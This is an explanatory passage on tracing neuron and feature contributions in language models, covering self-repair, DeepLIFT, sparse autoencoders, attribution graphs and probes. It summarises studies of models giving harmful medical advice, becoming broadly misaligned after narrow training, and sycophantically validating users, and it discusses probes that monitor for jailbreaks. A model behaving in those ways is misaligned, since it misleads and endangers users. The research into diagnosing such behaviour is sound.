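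Sometimes a later attention layer made up part of the lost contribution to the answer's logit. In other cases, late MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 7. Ablating the attention layer also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by 3. A score for the attention layer's direct effect alone would be 10, but a backward trace that also follows the path through the MLP gives 10 − 7 = 3, which matches the ablation.

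A backup component is harder to trace because it is inactive on the original run. Let p be the main component, b = ReLU(8 − p) its backup, and y = p + b the output:

| | Original run | With p set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 8 |
| y | 10 | 8 |

Ablating p lowers the output by only 2. The gradient through b is 0 on the original run, so gradient times activation gives p a score of 10. RelP also takes its multipliers from the actual prompt, so it misses b's effect in much the same way. DeepLIFT compares the prompt with a reference on which p is 0. From the reference to the prompt, p rises from 0 to 10 and b falls from 8 to 0, so DeepLIFT gives p a contribution of 10 − 8 = 2, the same as the ablation. But in a real model the reference changes many components at once, so DeepLIFT may not match the ablation of a single one.

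It is defensible to call the component p either important or unimportant, because it supplied the whole output on this run, but the output would have been almost as high without it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the original component or with the parts that would compensate for it, and leave the question open.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families and sizes, mostly in later layers, but did not establish that it grows with model size. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the output improved when they ablated a helpful head.

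Some of this compensation comes from normalisation. Suppose the final residual stream is (8, 6), which has a length of 10, and the answer's logit is the first number divided by the length, or 0.8. One head contributed (2, 0). Removing it leaves (6, 6), which has a length of 8.49, so the logit falls to 0.71. It would have fallen to 0.6 if the length had stayed at 10. The shorter length therefore offsets more than half the loss, even though no other component has responded.

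Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount. RelP freezes the normalisation factor, so its scores leave this effect out. Freezing the factor during the ablation too, one of the remedies Rushing and Nanda suggest, would make the comparison fairer.

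Single neurons also do some of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases studied. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the repairing neurons changed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't list them once and allow for them. Of the tokens where repair was strongest, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16 per cent.

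This does limited damage to circuit searches, because a search only has to decide which components belong in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head whose effect falls from 10 to 3 will still rank above hundreds of heads with effects near 0. Rushing and Nanda warn that borderline components may be wrongly included or excluded, and that the repair may be complete on some narrow tasks.

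### Neurons with several meanings

Even accurate scores only show that a neuron mattered. To understand the trace, a reader also has to know what the neuron responds to, which is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A common explanation is that a network needs to represent more properties than it has neurons. With four neurons, it could represent six properties by giving each one a different pair of neurons, so each neuron would be active for three of the six. This works as long as the properties rarely occur together. If all four neurons are active, there are three ways to split them into two pairs, and the activations don't show which two properties are present.

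In the subject-verb agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues describe in Llama 3.1 8B, one high-scoring neuron has positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another has negative activations on plural subjects in English and, less consistently, positive ones on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Both patterns are at least related to grammar. In the circuit that answers "Austin", the "say Austin" group includes a neuron described as responding to words ending in "un", and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. Someone who read these descriptions without the prompt might not guess what the neurons were doing.

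### Replacing neurons with learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the mixed meanings. It is a small extra network that takes a vector x from inside the model and computes a longer list of features:

f = ReLU(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

The SAE then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B had 32,768 features per layer, eight times the number of entries in x.

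A transcoder has a similar structure but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons in a trace.

Neither reconstruction is exact. If a vector is (2, 3) and the SAE rebuilds it as (1.8, 3.1), the remainder is (0.2, −0.1), and later layers may depend on it. A trace can include the remainder as an error term with its own score. If the features account for 7 of a logit of 10 and the error terms for 3, the scores still add up to 10, but 30 per cent of the logit is unexplained. Features can also split into narrower ones or absorb part of another feature's meaning, which brings back the problem they were meant to solve. Someone also has to train a set of features for each model.

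Researchers accepted these drawbacks because they believed that neuron circuits would be much larger. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons were only somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features with integrated gradients, and that the gap closed with RelP. Part of the apparent advantage of learned features therefore came from how earlier studies scored the neurons.

The comparison measured how many neurons or features a circuit needed, not how easily a person could understand them. A circuit of 200 features with one meaning each would be easier to read than a circuit of 200 neurons with three meanings each. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily. They tested models of several sizes but didn't measure whether the larger models' circuits were harder to understand.

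### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025. The graphs use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. A graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens, and its edges are the direct effects between them on one prompt. As in RelP, the backward calculation treats the nonlinear steps as constants.

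After discarding low-scoring nodes and edges, researchers have to interpret the rest. They look at the texts on which each feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes, then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and is about automating it. Anthropic's researchers traced the Dallas question this way before Arora and colleagues repeated the trace in Llama using neurons.

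Because the attention weights are also held constant, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the final position, but not why the attention heads read from "Dallas" instead of another word. If the difficult part of a task is finding the right word in a long text, the graph omits it. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to the queries and keys that determine attention. Arora and colleagues had not yet done the same for neurons.

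### Describing a trace automatically

ADAG starts from a RelP trace and replaces the manual grouping and labelling with four steps:

1. For each neuron, compute how much each earlier token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top five logits. Together these form its attribution profile.
2. Compare every pair of neurons by both halves of their profiles.
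3. Group neurons with similar profiles.
4. Have a language model describe what each group responds to and what it promotes, and test the descriptions.

The profiles are meant to improve on the usual method of looking at the words around the point where a neuron is active. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the text. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of what drove a neuron only in the first three layers.

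To compare two neurons, ADAG takes the harmonic mean of their input similarity a and output similarity c:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average gives 0.5. A negative similarity counts as zero, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions usually go into different groups. On the state-capital questions, with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had fully opposing effects, compared with about 10 per cent for a standard clustering method. But the groups were not sharply separated, with a separation score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also choose the number of groups by hand, and a different number could split or merge the neurons' apparent roles.

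To test a description, another language model reads it and predicts the group's scores on the same texts. The correlation between predicted and actual scores is the description's grade. Using eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with those of a human expert:

| | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the group responds to | 0.779 | 0.774 |
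| What the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model, which had 20 attempts at each description and kept the one with the best grade. For the outputs, the same model wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so it may have been better at using its own wording. The table shows that automatic descriptions can be useful, but it is weak evidence that they are better than descriptions written by people.

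ADAG then ran from start to finish on the capital questions, without human grouping. Llama originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas". Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Ablating most other groups had little effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether those groups were unimportant or other parts of the model compensated.

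A harder test used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous medical advice. A user in a hurry complains about the assistant's "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take, and the model may recommend taking all five. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then multiplied each group's activations by 0 or 2 on the original prompt and generated 50 answers each time. Without any change, 28 per cent of the answers were harmful. Four of the groups were:

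| Label | Neurons | Correlation with harmful advice across variants | Harmful answers at 0× | Harmful answers at 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |

The top two groups behaved as their correlations predicted. Removing the neurons that respond to "pills" made harmful advice far more common, and so did strengthening those that respond to "ridiculous". Removing the "pills" group also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 per cent, so this affected more than the model's caution.

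The other two groups behave the opposite way. Removing them eliminated harmful advice, even though both had higher scores on variants that produced less of it. Arora and colleagues suggest that the "urgent medication reminders" group is really responsible for following instructions in general. They don't explain the result for "medication safety deflection", whose label suggests that removing it would make harmful advice more common.

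## Why does tracing come after the fact, and can it come earlier?

DeepLIFT can't score a neuron until the network has computed its activation. The Rescale multiplier is Δy/Δx, and both differences are calculated from activations in forward passes. This delay is part of the method, but it can be very short. A language model computes its logits before it picks the next token, so software could trace the top token's logit and still stop the model from writing that token. If a model sends emails or runs commands, the trace could run after the model writes the email or command but before it is sent or executed. Tracing could start even sooner, from a hidden neuron, as soon as the forward pass has reached that neuron.

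The scores also explain only one output on one input, because the multipliers depend on how far each activation has moved from its reference, and that changes with the input. Arora and colleagues therefore allow a circuit's neurons and edges to differ from one input to the next. Averaging scores over many inputs gives a more general explanation, but it covers only those inputs.

People mostly trace outputs they already know are bad. The method doesn't require this, but tracing every token of a long answer can take hundreds of times as much computation as writing it, and someone then has to read the results. A company could still trace a random sample of ordinary outputs, or every output that is about to trigger a risky action.

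### What to keep for a later trace

Tracing an old output means repeating its forward pass, which requires the model's weights, the exact input and the tokens the model sampled. The input includes any hidden instructions, retrieved documents and tool results as well as the user's message. The sampled tokens are needed because language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a different answer. If the tokens were saved, software can run the prompt and answer through the model as fixed text and recover the activations.

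*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) suggests tracing text that the model sampled, instead of text from a person or another model. Otherwise the scores may show what could produce the text without showing what actually produced it.

The activations don't need to be saved, because they can be recomputed from the tokens and the model's weights. At four bytes per token, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, while its MLP activations in Llama 3.1 8B take up 9.2 gigabytes. One copy of the weights is enough for every conversation with that version of the model. If a company deletes an old model's weights, nobody can trace its outputs any more. Tracing a newer model on the same text would explain a different computation.

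The EU's AI Act uses "traceability" in another sense. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how the system operates. Such a log might show when someone used a system but lack the information needed to compute neuron scores. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

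### Why a trace doesn't forecast new outputs

Take three networks with a single input x:

P: y = ReLU(x − 3)

Q: y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 3.5)

R: y = ReLU(x − 3) + 10 × ReLU(1 − x)

The actual input is 5 and the reference is 0. Since x is the only input, summation-to-delta gives it the whole change in y:

| Network | y at 0 (reference) | y at 5 (actual input) | Contribution of x | y at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
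| P | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 10 | 2 | −8 | 3 |

In P and Q, x has the same score, but raising x to 6 increases P's output and decreases Q's. P and R behave identically around 5, but their scores have opposite signs. The contribution depends on the output at the reference, which may be unrelated to how the network behaves near the actual input.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. They imagine a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a little, and who has two possible answers in mind, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose. The theorem has four conditions:

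1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the references.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. The feature can take a continuous range of values around its actual value, and at least some of the references lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
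4. The family of models is flexible enough to include models that behave in either way near the actual input and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, every way of choosing an answer from the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of accepting "it rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting "it falls" when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit, so the scores can't guarantee better results than guessing.

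Much like the example above, the proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the actual input and changes the slope farther away until the output at the references produces any desired score.

A worst-case result might not apply to trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They then changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the change in output and which features had a large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

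### Does the theorem apply to DeepLIFT?

Bilodeau and colleagues tested five methods, but not DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT meets the completeness condition through summation-to-delta, but it doesn't always meet the linearity condition because its scores depend on how a network is built.

The two equivalent networks from Sundararajan and colleagues can be used to show this. Call their outputs A and B, and let

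y = x₁ + A − B

A and B are always equal, so y equals x₁. At (3, 1), with a reference of zeros, a linear method has to give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 0. With the Rescale rule, x₁ gets 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5 and x₂ gets −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The scores still add up to 3, but x₂ has a nonzero score even though it can't affect y.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover DeepLIFT, but the problem it describes still affects DeepLIFT because the networks P, Q and R don't rely on the linearity condition. Each has only one input, so summation-to-delta determines its score. Adding inputs with weights of zero wouldn't change this, since DeepLIFT gives them no score.

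The theorem doesn't apply to some uses of DeepLIFT. It assumes continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend only to discrete features with more than a few possible values. A letter of DNA is either present or absent, so a user wouldn't ask what happens when a G increases slightly. The theorem also doesn't apply when the user asks about the change in output between the reference and the actual input, which is the change DeepLIFT divides up.

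Someone who has the weights can also forecast the output on a new input by running the network on it, which takes about a third as much computation as a trace. Checking how the output changes across nearby inputs takes much more. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model with ten features whose output can't change faster than its inputs. Testing whether a 5 per cent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs, if the test is to catch over 90 per cent of such cases without false alarms. That is as much computation as several thousand traces.

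### Diagnosing a bad output

Tracing after the fact is most useful for diagnosis. The investigator already has the input and the bad output, so they don't need to predict the network's behaviour, only to find which parts of the network produced that output. If the trace points to a few neurons or features, the investigator can change them and check whether the behaviour goes away, which may lead to a repair.

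Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI used attribution this way on language models that sometimes misbehave. Their team had previously compared a model before and after the training that caused the misbehaviour, and looked for the sparse autoencoder features whose activations had changed the most. That approach requires two closely related models, and the features that change the most may not cause the behaviour.

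The newer method needs only one model. It samples several answers to the same prompt, including some that show the behaviour and some that don't, and scores each feature for each answer:

score = −(gradient of the loss) × (activation − average activation)

The loss is a number that falls as the answer becomes more probable. A positive score means that resetting the feature to its average is expected to make the answer less probable. The researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the good answer's score from the bad answer's score.

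For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on a prompt and an average activation of 1. If the gradient is −0.5 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, the scores are 1.5 and −0.3, and the difference is 1.8. Both scores use the same activation because the prompt is the same. Only the gradients differ, so a feature that supports both answers equally gets a difference of zero.

This approximation multiplies the gradient by the activation's difference from a reference, which is the average activation. It has the saturation problem that DeepLIFT was designed to fix, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that it is poor where the gradient is flat. They use it because their sparse autoencoders typically have 2 million features, too many to ablate separately.

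They tried the method on two models. One had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had started to misbehave more broadly, and for this model they compared 35 pairs of good and bad answers. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and for this one they compared 148 pairs. In each case, they took the 100 features with the largest score differences and steered with them one at a time, suppressing each feature in the misbehaving model and strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the new answers.

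Compared with the 100 features with the largest activation differences, more of these features changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature scored highest in both studies. It promoted tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent.

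The steering tests are good evidence that the method finds features that can cause or reduce the behaviour. They are weaker evidence about what caused the original bad answers, because strengthening a feature may have effects that the feature doesn't have at its normal activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report whether suppressing the features damaged the models' other abilities, which would matter if suppression were used as a repair. The method also can't start until someone has noticed the behaviour and collected examples.

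Researchers have so far made few diagnoses of this kind in language models. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of nearly 70 works, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) observe that most circuit research has studied simple grammar or arithmetic, and that very little has addressed real safety problems.

### Using old traces on new inputs

Some neurons matter on many similar inputs, so traces of past outputs can help people decide what to change before the network produces its next output. An early use was pruning, or removing parts of a network to make it smaller. In *Utilizing Explainable AI for Quantization and Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2020) used DeepLIFT to rank the neurons and filters within each layer. They decided how many to remove from each layer by separately testing how much damage it could tolerate.

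They pruned AlexNet, an early image network, on images of 102 categories of flowers. They computed the scores from 512 training images, using a blurred copy of each as its reference. After several rounds of pruning and retraining, the network had 2.03 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the original, and needed about a third of the multiplications. Its accuracy fell from 81.9 to 69.8 per cent.

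Sabih and colleagues also used DeepLIFT to remove 83 per cent of the weights from a different network, ResNet56, and got an error of 6.6 per cent on small photographs. The best earlier result they found was an error of 6.92 per cent with 85 per cent removed, so DeepLIFT was competitive but not clearly better. They point out that retraining makes the scores hard to judge, because it can make up for a poor choice of neurons. In a test without retraining, DeepLIFT's ranking did better than ranking by the size of the weights.

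Averaging can hide a neuron that matters only on rare inputs. A neuron that contributes 10 on one input in a thousand and nothing on the rest has an average contribution of 0.01, less than that of a neuron that contributes 0.05 every time. Pruning by average contribution would remove the first neuron, even if the rare input was an emergency.

Steering can use a neuron found in one trace to control the model on new inputs, without removing anything. In the trace of the Dallas question, the "say a capital" neuron had the highest score in its group. Arora and colleagues used that neuron to change the answer to most of 50 questions.

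But all 50 questions asked for the capital of the state containing a given city. The test shows that the result carries over to similar questions, but it doesn't show that the neuron would behave the same way in an essay about Texas. The best steering factor may also differ between questions, whereas a safeguard would need one chosen in advance.

### Choosing which neurons to run

Attribution can also affect a model while it is running. *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, MLSys 2026) uses it to save computation by skipping the neurons that matter least for the current token. In older models with ReLUs, many neurons have an activation of zero, and software can skip them without changing the output. Newer models such as Llama 3 use smoother activation functions and have almost no such neurons, so skipping neurons risks an error.

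Song and colleagues start with gradient times activation, using the log probability of the next token as the target. These scores assume that the other neurons keep running. Once the software skips some of them, the scores of the remaining neurons change, especially in later layers. Recomputing the scores after every layer would take too long, so they add a correction instead:

corrected score = activation × gradient + ½ × |activation| × √(sum of the squared gradients in the layer)

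The correction favours neurons with large activations, because skipping them could disturb later layers the most. The table shows the results when only some of the neurons run. The scores are BLEU scores, which measure the overlap with a correct answer or translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and task | All neurons | 80% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, answering questions | 33.9 | 32.2 | 29.6 | 26.8 |
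| Llama 3 8B, answering questions | 26.5 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 2B, answering questions | 10.7 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, translating German | 48.7 | 28.2 | 0.2 | not reported |

On the question-answering task, choosing neurons by these scores generally worked much better than choosing them by the size of their activations. For instance, with half the neurons running, Llama 3 got 24.5 using the corrected scores and 13.6 using activation size.

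Song and colleagues say that up to 70 per cent of the neurons can be skipped with an accuracy loss of less than 5 per cent, but the table doesn't support this as a general claim. At that level, Phi-2 loses 7.1 points, about a fifth of its score, and Gemma loses half. The 5 per cent seems to mean 5 BLEU points, which is a large loss from a score of 10 or 20. Translation fails completely with half the neurons running, and accuracy on a task with three possible answers falls from 77 to 35 per cent, which is close to guessing.

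Running fewer neurons also saves only limited time. With 30 per cent of its neurons running, Phi-2 took 1.06 seconds for a forward pass, including the time to load the model, compared with 1.59 seconds normally. With 60 per cent running, it took 1.78 seconds, because handling the skipped neurons also takes time.

A more basic difficulty is that computing the scores requires a forward and a backward pass, which is more work than the forward pass they are supposed to shorten. Song and colleagues call this impractical for every token. They propose computing the scores in advance on a small dataset, then training a small network to predict from the model's current activations which neurons to run. This predictor would act before the neurons run, but it would only estimate what a trace would find. Their paper gives no separate results for it, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy it would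 keep.

### Reading activations during the forward pass

A probe can give a warning earlier than tracing can, but it doesn't trace the output to neurons. It is a small classifier that reads a model's activations partway through the forward pass and estimates whether some property is present, such as a false statement or an attempt to get around the model's safety training. The simplest kind is a single neuron that applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that researchers train on labelled examples. On the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, such a probe takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for the model itself, so running it on every token adds almost no computation.

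According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have used probes successfully to detect hallucinations, jailbreaks and bias. The main weakness of probes is that one trained on one task or dataset often works poorly on another, though training on more varied data has partly solved this. When a single weighted sum can't separate safe cases from unsafe ones, researchers use more complex classifiers.

A probe can detect a property without showing where it came from. If a probe for false statements gives a positive result, the cause might be a misleading document in the prompt or a wrong fact in the model's weights. The probe may also respond to something that merely often occurs with false statements, such as an unusual topic.

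Tracing could help here, because a probe's output can be the target of a backward pass. Software could run the probe on every token and, only when it raised an alarm, trace its score back to the earlier neurons and tokens that increased it. This could happen before the model finished its answer. The trace would explain what caused the alarm, but the alarm could still be false.

### Training a network that is easier to trace

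The remaining option is to change the network before it produces any outputs. Most of the difficulty of tracing connections comes from their number, and a weight of zero removes a connection. Suppose every layer has 1,000 neurons. If each neuron takes input from the whole layer before it, 1,000⁴ = 10¹² paths lead back from one neuron through four layers. The number falls to 10⁴ if training leaves each neuron with only ten nonzero input weights.

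Gao and colleagues took this approach in 2025 by training weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. Arora and colleagues cite their work as evidence that building sparsity into a model makes it easier to interpret. They also point to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. The unused MLPs contribute nothing to that token's output, so a trace can leave them out. Designers chose this structure mainly to save computation, so easier tracing may sometimes be a side effect.

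Sparse weights restrict what a network can learn, so a weight-sparse model may need more neurons or more training to match an ordinary one. They also don't help with existing models, because a weight-sparse model needs to be trained from the start. Tracing such a model still requires a forward pass, and the scores still apply to one input at a time, but a person is more likely to be able to follow the connections once the trace is done.
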